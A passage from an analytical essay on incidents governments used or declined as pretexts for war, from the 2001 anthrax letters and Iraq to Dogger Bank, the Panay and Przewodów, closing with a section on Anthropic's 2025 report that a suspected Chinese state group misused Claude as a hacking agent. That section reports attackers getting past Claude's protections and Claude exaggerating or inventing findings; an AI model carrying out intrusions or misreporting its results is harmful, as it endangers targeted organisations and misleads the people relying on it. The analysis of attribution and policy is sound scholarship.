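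Ivins's guilt is still open to some doubt, but the theory that Iraq sent the letters is hardly plausible. If the Justice Department is right that Ivins sent them, the nearest parallel is Mukden, where a few officers staged an attack to push their own government into acting, though Ivins had the far smaller aim of saving a vaccine.

### Money and laws

The letters changed American spending very quickly. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) gives these totals, in millions of dollars, for fiscal years that end on 30 September:

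| | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal biodefence | 1,327 | 4,970 | 5,604 | 7,206 | 9,509 |
| Health department | 324 | 2,980 | 4,035 | 3,704 | 4,148 |
| Project BioShield | – | – | – | 885 | 2,469 |

Project BioShield was a fund for buying vaccines and drugs that had no other market. Its first contract, worth $877.5 million, was for a new anthrax vaccine on which Ivins held two patents. Willman says the Army had put this vaccine "beyond the backburner" before the letters.

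Fear of further attacks was a sincere and reasonable reason for much of this spending, since the letters had shown how unprepared the country was. But a good deal of the money went to things that health officials also wanted for other reasons. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, counted $78.8 billion for civilian biodefence between 2001 and 2014, including the proposed budget for 2014. Only $13.9 billion of it was for programmes with no other purpose. The rest also paid for such things as hospital preparedness and basic research on infectious disease.

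The discovery of an insider made little difference to this policy. If the danger came from an American scientist with access to the laboratory, the obvious remedy was to control who handled the spores. Willman argues that the government instead enlisted thousands more people to handle them, and that defenders of the biodefence community blocked much tighter controls. Annual civilian biodefence spending was $5.5 billion in 2008, when the FBI named Ivins, and $5.7 billion two years later.

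Congress also passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, during the scare. The letters probably hurried the last stage of a law that the 11 September attacks had already made very likely. Willman says that after the letters there was no chance of further debate, but the timing only partly supports this. The Bush administration had sent Congress its draft in September, before anyone knew of the letters. The Senate passed its version on 11 October and the House on 12 October, three days before an aide opened the letter to Daschle. The blogger emptywheel's *Anthrax Timeline* (2008) puts the final votes on 24 and 25 October, after the two postal workers had died.

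### Powell's vial

By October 2002, when Congress debated authorising war with Iraq, the letters had become part of the general sense of danger. Senator Tom Harkin, a liberal Democrat from Iowa, mentioned them alongside the hijackings when he explained his vote in favour. In 2004, Richard Cohen, a *Washington Post* columnist who had supported the war and come to regret it, described his reasoning about Saddam Hussein: "I linked him to anthrax, which I linked to Sept. 11."

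On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell held up a small vial at the UN Security Council and said that less than a teaspoon of dry anthrax in an envelope had shut down the Senate in 2001 and killed two postal workers. He immediately turned to the 8,500 litres of anthrax that Iraq had declared (*Remarks to the United Nations Security Council*), then said that Saddam "has not verifiably accounted for even one teaspoonful" (quoted in UN News, 2024).

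Powell never said that Iraq had sent the letters. His point about quantities was true whoever had sent them, much as McKinley's argument about an unsafe harbour did not depend on who had laid the supposed mine. But he had associated Iraq with the most vivid example of anthrax his audience knew. He did not mention the FBI's interest in an American scientist, which the press had covered heavily six months earlier. Willman calls the use of the letters a pretext for war. That fairly describes this passage but is too strong for the speech as a whole, most of which was about Iraq's weapons and its alleged links to terrorists.

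### Had Bush already decided?

The letters were a small part of the case for war, so the administration's motives are easier to judge from the wider record. On the afternoon of 11 September 2001, according to an aide's notes, Rumsfeld asked for the best information quickly, to judge whether it was good enough to justify hitting Saddam Hussein at the same time as the al-Qaeda leader, Osama bin Laden. He already had Saddam in mind as a target when he asked for the evidence. In November Bush told him to update the plans for a war with Iraq.

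The best-known document is the Downing Street memorandum, the minutes of a meeting that the British prime minister, Tony Blair, held on 23 July 2002. The head of British foreign intelligence, just back from Washington, reported that Bush wanted to remove Saddam by force and to justify it by terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, and that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, the historian John Prados (2008) writes that the CIA had drafted its public paper on Iraqi weapons by July 2002, before anyone had requested the National Intelligence Estimate, the formal assessment that should have come first. Paul Pillar, who oversaw American intelligence analysis on the Middle East at the time, wrote in 2006 that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made.

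The official inquiries put most of the blame on the intelligence agencies. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that most of the main judgements in the October 2002 estimate went beyond the evidence, but it found no sign that officials had pressured analysts into changing them. A presidential commission agreed in 2005. It called the agencies "dead wrong" on almost everything about Iraq's weapons and judged documents about uranium from Niger to be "transparently forged", as The Christian Science Monitor's *Yellowcake to 'Plamegate'* recounts. It also said analysts had worked in an atmosphere that did not encourage scepticism. The commission was not asked to examine how politicians had used the intelligence.

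The evidence for Iraqi biological weapons was especially weak. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados 2007) collects documents on an Iraqi exile in Germany, codenamed Curveball, who made up a story about mobile germ-weapon laboratories. German intelligence officers controlled access to him, and American analysts based much of their biological case on reports they could not check. Some CIA officers have said they warned their superiors before Powell used the story at the UN, but the agency's director denied receiving a warning.

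Jervis reviewed the intelligence failure after the inquiries and concluded that most analysts had erred sincerely. Saddam had hidden weapons before and obstructed inspectors for years, and analysts could think of no good reason for him to obstruct them if he had nothing to hide. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war made similar assumptions. Jervis thought better work would have made the agencies less certain but probably would not have led them to the right answer. He acknowledged that the political climate had discouraged them from reconsidering.

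Jervis and Pillar can both be right, because they mostly describe different people. The analysts could honestly believe, on weak evidence, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, while the president's advisers treated that belief as useful. There is also good evidence that the advisers shared it. The same Downing Street minutes show British officials worrying about what would happen if Saddam used such weapons on the first day, and American soldiers crossed into Iraq in March 2003 with protective suits.

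Congress had made Saddam's removal an aim of American policy in 1998, three years before the anthrax letters, and several men who had publicly called for it were running the Pentagon by 2001. But Bush had not ordered an invasion before the 11 September attacks. Intelligence agencies believed that Iraq had biological weapons, so officials who said so were repeating a false assessment. A 2008 Senate report found, however, that the intelligence contradicted claims by Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney that Saddam was prepared to give such weapons to terrorists for attacks on the United States.

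Officials handled doubts about the intelligence badly. The public version of the October 2002 intelligence estimate left out much of the dissent in the secret one. Their response to the UN inspections was worse. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and visited hundreds of sites without finding the suspected weapons stockpiles. On 7 March 2003 their chief, Hans Blix, said he needed some more months. Bush invaded within two weeks. Saddam's record gave Bush some reason to distrust a finding of no weapons, and an army could not wait in the desert indefinitely, but if Bush's decision depended on the weapons, he had a strong reason to give Blix the time. In December 2005 Bush accepted that much of the intelligence had been wrong but said that removing Saddam had still been the right decision.

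In the threshold model, Bush and his closest advisers wanted so much to remove Saddam that a moderate suspicion was enough for them to act, and this desire probably made them more suspicious as well. Motivated misperception therefore describes them better than a simple lie, although they used weapons of mass destruction partly as a pretext. Wolfowitz said in 2003 that the administration had settled on the weapons because they were the one reason everyone could agree on.

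The Iraq war would very probably have happened without the anthrax letters. The Senate authorised it by 77 votes to 23, so the letters would have had to sway many senators to decide the outcome. The 11 September attacks had a much stronger effect on what Americans feared and on what Bush was willing to risk. But the letters had already made people afraid to open their post, so Powell did not have to explain why a teaspoon of anthrax was dangerous.

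## Incidents that governments chose not to use: Dogger Bank, the Panay and Przewodów

A war or an invasion followed each incident described so far, so those cases are a poor guide to how often governments let an incident pass. Three other incidents killed people and could have started wars, but did not. Russian warships fired on British fishing boats in 1904, Japanese aircraft sank an American gunboat in 1937, and a missile hit a Polish village during a Russian bombardment of Ukraine in 2022.

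### Dogger Bank, 1904

In October 1904 Russia was losing a war with Japan, and Vice-Admiral Zinovy Rozhestvensky was taking 42 ships from the Baltic to the Far East. Lebow's *Accidentes y crisis*, the Spanish translation of a 1978 article, describes how Rozhestvensky's crews came to expect a Japanese ambush in European waters. A Russian officer in Copenhagen had hired agents to look for signs of one, and the agents, anxious to earn their pay, reported suspicious boats in remote Norwegian and Danish harbours.

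An international commission later reconstructed the events of the night of 21 October, and the American ambassador in London sent its report home in *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State* (1905). The transport Kamchatka, which had fallen behind with engine trouble, fired on a Swedish ship and other vessels, and at 8.45 p.m. radioed that torpedo boats were attacking it "on all sides". Rozhestvensky calculated that these boats could catch up with him at about one in the morning.

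At about one o'clock his lookouts saw a green rocket and then what looked like an unlit vessel coming towards them. The rocket was a signal to about thirty Hull trawlers on which way to trawl. The lookouts thought they saw a torpedo boat in the searchlight, and the admiral gave the order to fire. Almost at once they saw a trawler in the light, and he signalled to his ships not to shoot at trawlers, but the lookouts then saw a second suspicious vessel on the other side. The firing lasted ten to twelve minutes. It killed two fishermen, wounded six and sank a boat. The Russians also hit their own cruiser Aurora, which the commissioners suspected the lookouts had mistaken for a torpedo boat in the first place. Another Russian division had passed the same trawlers shortly before, put a searchlight on them, seen that they were harmless and sailed on.

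A false warning had led the crews to expect an attack, and they interpreted unclear sights to fit it, as happened in the Gulf of Tonkin sixty years later. Rozhestvensky also had good reason to want the vessels to be harmless. Britain was Japan's ally and had a far stronger navy than his, and a clash with it could have ended his voyage. This is the clearest case of sincere error in the group because he acted on what he expected to see, even though he would have wanted it to be false.

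Ministers in London knew who had fired, but not why or whether it would happen again. Crowds protested in Trafalgar Square, and an election was approaching. Most of the cabinet disliked Russia, and Admiral Sir John Fisher, the new head of the Royal Navy, saw an excellent chance to destroy the Russian fleet. The foreign secretary, Lord Lansdowne, wanted better relations with Russia. He blamed a Russian habit of firing before investigating, and thought this would continue unless Britain forced Russia to respect the rules of the sea.

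The tsar telegraphed his regret, but Lansdowne and the prime minister, Arthur Balfour, suspected him of stalling while the fleet got away. On 26 October they demanded that it stop at the Spanish port of Vigo and put ashore the officers responsible, and that Russia hold a full and impartial inquiry. They wanted an answer before Balfour spoke in Southampton on the 28th. According to Lebow, Britain had 28 battleships and 44 cruisers near Gibraltar by that night, and Balfour put the chance of war at 50 per cent. Rozhestvensky's report made things worse by claiming that two torpedo boats had attacked him and that the trawlers seemed to be helping them.

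The hardest point was Britain's demand that its own officials take part in the inquiry, which the Russians found humiliating. Austria-Hungary went to war in 1914 after Serbia refused a similar demand, but the British were willing to consider a substitute. The French ambassador, Paul Cambon, suggested an international commission. France was Russia's ally and had recently settled its quarrels with Britain. The Russian foreign minister presented the proposal to the tsar as his own idea, knowing that the tsar had promoted international arbitration. The tsar's acceptance reached London on the morning of the speech, and Balfour cut the passages that amounted to a declaration of war.

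In February 1905 most of the commissioners found that there had been no torpedo boats and that the firing was unjustified. The Russian commissioner still believed that suspicious vessels had been present. The report ended by saying that its findings cast no discredit on the admiral's military qualities or humanity, which presumably made it easier for Russia to accept. Russia paid £66,000 in compensation, so Britain got a remedy without making Russia admit that its admiral had imagined the torpedo boats.

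### The Panay, 1937

The fighting that began at the Marco Polo Bridge in July 1937 had reached Nanjing, the Chinese capital, by December. The Panay was one of several American gunboats that protected American citizens along the Yangtze. On 12 December Japanese naval aircraft sank it at anchor upstream of the city, along with three oil tankers, and killed three Americans.

Japanese officials apologised before Washington had worked out what had happened. The foreign minister, Hirota Koki, went to the American embassy in person, and the ambassador in Washington called the attack a "very grave blunder". They blamed poor visibility. Peifer's *Presidential Crisis Decision Making*, which draws on American diaries and dispatches, describes the evidence against this explanation. Survivors reported that aircraft had dived on the lifeboats and machine-gunned them. The US Navy's court of inquiry found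 that a Japanese powerboat had also fired on the Panay after the air attack, and that soldiers had then boarded it. Six bombers had come within about 600 feet of the ships in an attack lasting more than twenty minutes, and the court thought it "utterly inconceivable" that the airmen did not know whose ships they were attacking.

President Franklin Roosevelt considered several ways to hit back at Japan. At a cabinet meeting on 17 December the navy secretary, Claude Swanson, called for war while Japan was tied down in China. Roosevelt preferred a distant blockade, which he thought could bring Japan to its knees within a year. American ships would cover the ocean from the Aleutian Islands to Guam, and British ships from Guam to Singapore. He also had the Treasury look for a legal way to seize Japanese assets. Each plan needed British help, and even a rumour of naval talks with Britain would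 have caused uproar in Congress. In a Gallup poll that August, 54 per cent of Americans had wanted to withdraw all American troops from China. A Treasury official told his superior that going to war over the incident would be even more "cockeyed" than joining the First World War.

Japan made it easier for the United States to show restraint. It dismissed the admiral who commanded its naval aircraft around Shanghai, offered compensation and promised new precautions. In a note of 24 December, it called the attack "entirely due to a mistake". By the time the note arrived, the administration already had the naval court's findings and an equally damning State Department report. On Christmas Day Secretary of State Cordell Hull replied that the note was "responsive" to American requests, which closed the matter.

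Few people around Roosevelt believed Japan's explanation. Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, wrote in his diary that Washington had accepted it although "we know, and are apparently in a position to prove," that the attack was deliberate. Hull called the claim of an accident "the lamest of lame excuses" in his memoirs. He blamed Japanese commanders in China, and had already spoken of "wild, runaway, half-insane Army and Navy officials" there. But he had no proof against the government in Tokyo, and without it he saw no occasion for war. That distinction was reasonable after Mukden, where officers in the field had deceived their own cabinet, but it does not explain why the United States let the word "mistake" stand.

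Lebow argues that a government wishing to avoid a confrontation may call something an accident when it knows otherwise, and that this usually needs the tacit help of the other side's leaders. This is the reverse of a pretext. In the threshold model, a policy that is more burdensome in its own right has a higher threshold, which reaches 1 at *D* = −10 when *B* = 10 and *C* = 30 as before. Below that value of *D*, the government holds back even when it is certain of the rival's guilt, because the burden of acting outweighs anything it could gain by punishing the attack. The truth about the incident then matters as little as it does to a government looking for an excuse to act. Roosevelt was probably close to this point on war, though he was plainly willing to consider less burdensome measures.

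### The Panay newsreels

Two newsreel cameramen were on board the Panay, and a popular story holds that some of their film was cut. The journalist Hamilton Perry wrote in 1969 that one of them, Norman Alley of Universal, had been asked to remove about 30 feet showing low-level attacks, presumably to protect the settlement, and that Alley had shown him the missing footage. Peifer points out that Alley's 1941 memoir does not mention any cut, and that Universal advertised the film as uncensored and unedited.

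Reports from the time do not support the story either. A Washington cable in the New Zealand newspaper *Northern Advocate* on 29 December 1937 reported that the government would not censor the films even by suggestion, and that neither Roosevelt nor State Department officials would see them first. This was only a statement of intent, and two cabinet members and the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee did watch Alley's film privately on 31 December. Peifer does not mention Roosevelt as being there. The online retelling *USS Panay Incident* (2025) says that he viewed the film before its release and that the naval court examined it. The court cannot have done so, because its findings had reached Washington by Christmas and a New Jersey laboratory developed Alley's film only on 30 December.

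For the same reason, any cut would have come too late to affect the settlement, although it might still have kept the public calm. The film was also less conclusive than the story suggests. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's digital archive, the other cameraman's reel did not show the Panay's flag because it was out of view from where he filmed. The best evidence against the Japanese account came from the survivors, and the US government already had that evidence when it settled.

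### Przewodów, 2022

On the afternoon of 15 November 2022 a missile struck a grain-drying plant in Przewodów, a Polish village about four miles from Ukraine, and killed two men. Russia had launched 96 missiles and drones at Ukraine that day. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, so a deliberate Russian strike could have brought the alliance into the war.

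Most people at first assumed that Russia was responsible. According to a commentary from the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, a Russian denial carried little weight because a Dutch court was about to give its verdict on the 2014 shooting down of the airliner MH17 over Ukraine, for which Russia had also denied responsibility. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, Russia's record had given observers a high prior belief in its guilt. The Polish foreign ministry correctly called the missile Russian-produced, but that did not identify who had fired it, since the Russian and Ukrainian armies both used the Soviet-designed S-300.

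The parties wanted different answers:

- Ukraine had most to gain from a Russian attack on NATO territory. President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that evening that Russian missiles had hit Poland and called it a significant escalation. His foreign minister dismissed talk of a Ukrainian missile as a conspiracy theory, and the next day an adviser urged European countries to "close the sky" over Ukraine.
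- Russia wanted the missile to be Ukrainian, and its defence ministry identified the fragments as parts of an S-300 that Ukraine had fired.
- The United States was arming Ukraine but did not want to fight Russia, so an accident suited it best.
- Poland was the injured state and had reason to fear both an unanswered attack and a war. President Andrzej Duda said that night that there was no evidence of who had fired the missile, while the government raised the alert level of some army units.

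At a summit in Bali, President Joe Biden soon said that the missile's trajectory made it unlikely to have come from Russia. News reports said that a NATO aircraft over Poland had tracked it on radar and that the alliance and Poland had received the data. Within a day American officials, Duda and NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, all judged that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile. Michigan Public (2022) reported that Stoltenberg also said "This is not Ukraine's fault" and that Russia bore the ultimate responsibility for waging the war. This position let the allies accept an awkward finding without weakening their support for Ukraine.

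Polish prosecutors reached the same conclusion in September 2023. They reportedly knew the launch site, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Polish investigators say Ukrainian air defence missile fell in Przewodów* (2023). The Ukrainian crew had fired two missiles at the same target, and the second flew on after the first hit the target. NATO had used radar data to decide its response within a day, but Kyiv still disputed the missile's origin. Zelensky said on 16 November that he had no doubt the missile was not Ukrainian, then admitted on the 17th that he did not know for certain what had happened. Interfax-Ukraine reported that Ukraine never answered Poland's requests for legal help, which the Polish justice minister blamed on a decision at a high political level. Amru's *The investigation into the fall of the rocket in Pshevodovo was suspended* records that prosecutors eventually suspended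 the case.

Zelensky's first statement was a natural mistake during a bombardment, but his later certainty looks more like motivated misperception. When Duda was asked in 2025 whether Zelensky had pressed him to call the missile Russian, he answered "you could say that", and added that he had seen it as an attempt to draw Poland into the war. Duda was recalling events from nearly three years earlier and had by then left office.

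The allies would probably have avoided war even if the missile that hit Przewodów had been Russian. A month later a Russian cruise missile apparently crossed some 500 kilometres of Poland before crashing in a forest near Bydgoszcz, and NATO did not retaliate. But that missile killed nobody. Without the radar data, the allies would also have had to argue about Przewodów in public, with Kyiv insisting that Russia was to blame.

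### Interests and evidence

Lebow concluded from Dogger Bank, the Maine and the Panay that the injured state's interests decide whether it treats an event as an accident or a provocation, and that either reading can be made to fit almost any case. Przewodów is evidence against the second claim. Ukraine had as strong an interest in having the missile treated as a Russian attack as any government had in its reading of the earlier incidents, but it could not persuade allies who had their own radar tracks. Treating the incident as an accident was convenient for Washington and also correct, so convenience alone does not show that a government is pretending.

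Lebow also found that the number of deaths poorly predicts whether a crisis follows, and that an injured state is more likely to press its demands if it expects the harm to happen again. The second finding fits Britain in 1904 better than the United States in 1937. Hull had predicted months earlier that "sooner or later" some incident in China would kill Americans, but the administration still settled within two weeks. Opposition at home influenced the administration more than the likelihood of another attack.

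| Test | Dogger Bank: the admiral | Dogger Bank: the British cabinet | Panay: Washington | Przewodów: Washington and Warsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior policy | To reach the Pacific, with no quarrel with Britain | Divided between hostility to Russia and better relations | To stay out of the war in China | To help Ukraine without fighting Russia |
| Evidence at the time | False warnings that he could not check | Fishermen's accounts and shell fragments | Strongly against a mistake, but no proof against Tokyo | A Russian bombardment, then radar tracks |
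| Treatment of doubts | Insisted on the torpedo boats | Left the facts to a commission | Recorded them in private, then settled | Admitted that the cause was unknown |
| Effect of correction | Tried to spare the trawlers, but kept to his story | Came after the crisis had ended | None on the settlement | Ended talk of a Russian attack |
| Policy without the incident | No reason to fire | No ultimatum | The same | The same |

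The American response to the Panay differed most clearly from NATO's response to Przewodów on the third test. American officials wrote one thing in their diaries and accepted another in public, as officials using a pretext do. But accepting Japan's explanation was easier to reverse than going to war on a pretext. Two days before settling, Roosevelt secretly ordered a naval planner to London to discuss joint action in case of war with Japan, and the Treasury's work on seizing assets led to a new office for controlling foreign funds in 1940. Roosevelt had accepted Japan's explanation without having to rely on it, whereas McKinley could not have reopened the question of the Maine once American troops were in Cuba.

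## Anthropic's 2025 report of Chinese hacking with Claude

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI system Claude, accused a Chinese state group of using Claude for espionage against about thirty organisations. Anthropic held nearly all the evidence, whereas NATO had radar tracks to compare with Ukraine's account of the missile that fell on Przewodów three years earlier. American politicians cited the report in support of laws and trade controls that several of them already wanted, and critics accused Anthropic of publishing it to promote policies it favoured.

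### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company noticed in mid-September. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, and the hackers got into "a handful" of them. Over ten days Anthropic closed the accounts involved, warned the organisations affected and contacted the authorities.

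Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work as an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps by itself. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the work would otherwise have taken about ten people but was not fully automatic, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. People had to check the results, because Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up. They also chose the targets and approved the main steps, so the open question was who they were.

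Anthropic attributed the hacking to a "Chinese state-sponsored group", which it labelled GTG-1002. In a shorter public summary, Anthropic said it held this view "with high confidence", but the full report gave no reasons for it. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* reports that one critic asked Claude whether the report contained any proof that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, and Claude answered that it contained none.

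### Why Anthropic blamed China

Anthropic gave some of its reasons later. Klein listed several for CyberScoop, and Logan Graham, who runs the team that tests Claude for dangerous abilities, gave a similar list to two House subcommittees on 17 December. House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026) is the record of that hearing. The evidence was of three kinds:

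- The hackers hid behind a private network, and their infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups. This is potentially the strongest evidence, but Anthropic did not publish the details.
- The targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would probably want. Other countries' spies would want much of it too.
- The operators worked from nine to six with a lunch break, took weekends off and stopped for a Chinese holiday. An impostor could copy this timetable, and several other countries share China's time zone.

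Klein said there was more that he could not divulge.

This evidence makes it fairly likely that the hackers were in China. The claim that the state sponsored them depends much more on the unpublished details. Hackers can do advanced work without working for a state. According to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026), Anthropic later found a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to discover unknown flaws in a major security product. Two of its members were undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

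AI also removes some of the usual clues to who carried out an attack. Investigators often recognise a group by its custom software, but the 2025 hackers relied mostly on freely available tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who was behind an operation. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that attackers' techniques will converge as they adopt AI agents, which would make attribution much harder. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled and patient hacking group.) Investigators with fewer clues will rely more on their prior beliefs. China's long record of cyber espionage justifies strong initial suspicion, as Russia's record did at Przewodów, but it is not evidence about this campaign.

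### What Anthropic held back

Security researchers complained mainly that the report had no indicators of compromise, the traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that let other organisations check whether the same intruders have been in their systems. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on. The Stack quoted a pseudonymous critic, djnn, who wrote that little of the information was verifiable. The Stack also noted that the security firm Volexity had published indicators a month earlier, when it reported that suspected Chinese hackers were using AI. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Toby Murray, a computer scientist in Melbourne, made a similar comparison with government reports on Chinese hacking.

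Klein replied that Anthropic had given the indicators to technology firms, research laboratories and others it had sharing agreements with, but did not want to make them public. Mike Bell, the founder of a security company, pointed out in SC Media's *Anthropic's AI disclosure* that no government had yet backed the attribution. He added that missing evidence did not make the claims false, since victims and agencies often need time before they can speak.

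Companies and governments commonly withhold evidence about who carried out an attack, because it can show the hackers how investigators caught them. This is a reasonable defence of leaving out the attribution evidence, but a weaker defence of leaving out the indicators, which security firms regularly publish. Outside researchers could also have used the indicators to check the attribution, by comparing the hackers' network with those of known Chinese groups.

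Anthropic did publish indicators in its September 2026 report, which Martin says security experts largely applauded. That report also blamed a Russian group for a separate campaign, and the company could cite Microsoft's published findings as outside support. It had offered nothing comparable for its accusation against China.

No government appears to have publicly confirmed or refuted that accusation since, though Beijing denied any involvement, according to The Express Tribune. Many later accounts repeat it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, gives the "high confidence" attribution and cites Anthropic's report. Anthropic's September 2026 report used the weaker phrase "suspected state-sponsored" for the 2025 campaign, but it described other groups the same way, so the wording may not mean that Anthropic had become less confident.

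Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model when they had private ones and the company was likely to catch them. She suggested they might have wanted the US government to notice. Graham testified that they had gone to great lengths to hide, which counts against her suggestion. He said they chose Claude because American limits on chip exports had held Chinese AI back, and he used this as an argument for keeping the limits.

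### How the accusation grew in Washington

On 26 November 2025 three Republican chairmen invited Anthropic to testify. Their press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025), described an attack "against the U.S. company", although the hackers had misused Anthropic's product rather than broken into its systems. Graham corrected this at the hearing, and also said in writing that the targets were foreign governments and global companies. Yet Seth Magaziner, a Democratic congressman, said at the hearing that the Chinese government had just launched the first AI-powered cyberattack "against our country". Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* later described about 30 American targets. Some of the companies may have been American, but Anthropic had not said that all of the targets were.

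Each speaker probably believed what he said. As with the Tonkin intercepts, the claim became simpler and more alarming as people passed it on, and here the changes made it more useful to American politicians.

Lawmakers used the incident for several purposes. Magaziner and another Democrat, Shri Thanedar, attacked President Donald Trump's recent decision to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China. Thanedar also wanted to renew a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. The Republican chairmen connected the incident to the danger that quantum computers might break today's encryption, which Anthropic's report had not mentioned. Their press release promoted two cybersecurity bills, one of which the House had already passed in the previous Congress.

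Trump approved the chip sales within five weeks of Anthropic's report. His administration could have used the report as an excuse to tighten controls on China, but it did not.

### The charge of regulatory capture

The argument about Anthropic's motives began as soon as the report came out. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, called for urgent regulation of AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning that a company was trying to shape the rules in its own favor. LeCun accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, regulated out of existence. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* notes that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had made a similar accusation. TechRadar's *Experts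 cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that others suspected a commercial motive, since the report also advertised Claude's abilities.

Anthropic was already advocating policies that the incident could support. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for chip controls in January 2025, and in July the company had proposed that the largest AI developers disclose how they test for dangers. At the December hearing, Graham used the hacking campaign to support both policies and asked Congress to give the government's testing of AI models a basis in law.

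But the November report did not ask for new laws. It urged security teams to use AI for defence, called for better safeguards and more information sharing, and admitted that hackers had got round Anthropic's own protections. The rules Graham requested would have applied mainly to large developers, including Anthropic, and would not have banned open models. LeCun also had an interest in the argument, because Meta had built much of its AI strategy on releasing its models openly.

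The attackers' nationality mattered most to Anthropic's case for chip controls. An attack by criminals would have supported its case for testing and disclosure equally well, but only a Chinese attack would have supported controls on exports to China. Those controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Anthropic's interest in the controls is a reason to want independent evidence for the attribution, but it is not evidence that the attribution was wrong. Anthropic has also reported misuse by Russian spies, a French-speaking hacktivist and ordinary criminals, so it does not attribute every case to China.

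### American aims towards Chinese AI

By 2026 many American officials were more worried about Chinese companies copying American models than about Chinese hackers using them. Their concern was distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers often do this legitimately, with their own models or with permission. In February 2026 OpenAI made allegations of unauthorised distillation to Congress, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of extracting Claude's abilities this way.

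On 23 April Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of copying American models on an industrial scale. His memorandum promised to help companies detect the copying and to look for ways to punish it (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). The same week the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill to identify those responsible and impose penalties, including sanctions. China's Foreign Ministry called the accusations groundless and a smear on the country's AI industry. The Chinese embassy in Washington said China valued intellectual property and opposed the "unjustified suppression" of its companies.

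In July the administration accused Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's Fable model to build its own model, Kimi. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, which would require suppliers to have a licence to provide a company with American technology. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that officials still supported ordinary distillation and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than the leading models.

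### Grievance and pretext

A government acting on a grievance should care whether the complaint is true. The copying of American models looks like a real grievance. Two companies have described it in some detail, and CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic repeated the charge in September. But most of the evidence comes from the companies harmed by the copying, and it is hard to check. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, compared finding unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests to looking for needles in an enormous haystack.

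A real grievance can still become a pretext, as the murder at Sarajevo did. One sign would be that the punishment stays the same while the reason for it changes. Before the administration accused Moonshot of theft, it had considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List because of the risks of open-source models. A ban on firms that copied would address the grievance, but a ban on all Chinese models would need another justification, such as security. Cheap Chinese models were also taking customers from American companies, which gave some of those companies a reason to want a ban whether or not Chinese firms had copied.

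The administration also had reasons for restraint. In April, Chan thought Trump might not want to upset President Xi Jinping before a planned visit to Beijing. In the threshold model, the value the government placed on acting against Chinese AI (*D*) therefore depended on the measure and changed from month to month. A cyberattack blamed on China could help officials who wanted sanctions or a ban prevail over those who did not.

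| Test | Anthropic, on the hacking | Members of Congress, on the hacking | The administration, on copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior policy | Chip controls and disclosure rules | Chip controls and cybersecurity bills | American leadership in AI, and possible blacklisting of Chinese laboratories |
| Evidence at the time | Its own records, mostly unpublished | Anthropic's account | Companies' complaints, hard to check |
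| Treatment of doubts | Admitted Claude's errors but withheld much of the attribution evidence | Often treated the attribution as fact | Separated covert copying from ordinary distillation |
| Effect of correction | Corrected a figure for the attack's speed within a day, but nobody has disproved the attribution | Not tested | Not tested |
| Policy without the incident | Much the same | Much the same | Some action likely, for other reasons |

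These results do not show that Anthropic used the hacking campaign as a pretext. It wanted chip controls before the campaign and cited the campaign as a new example, but its case for them did not depend on it. A sincere belief that China was responsible fits the record best, and that belief may well be correct. Outsiders cannot rule out motivated misperception without seeing the rest of the evidence.

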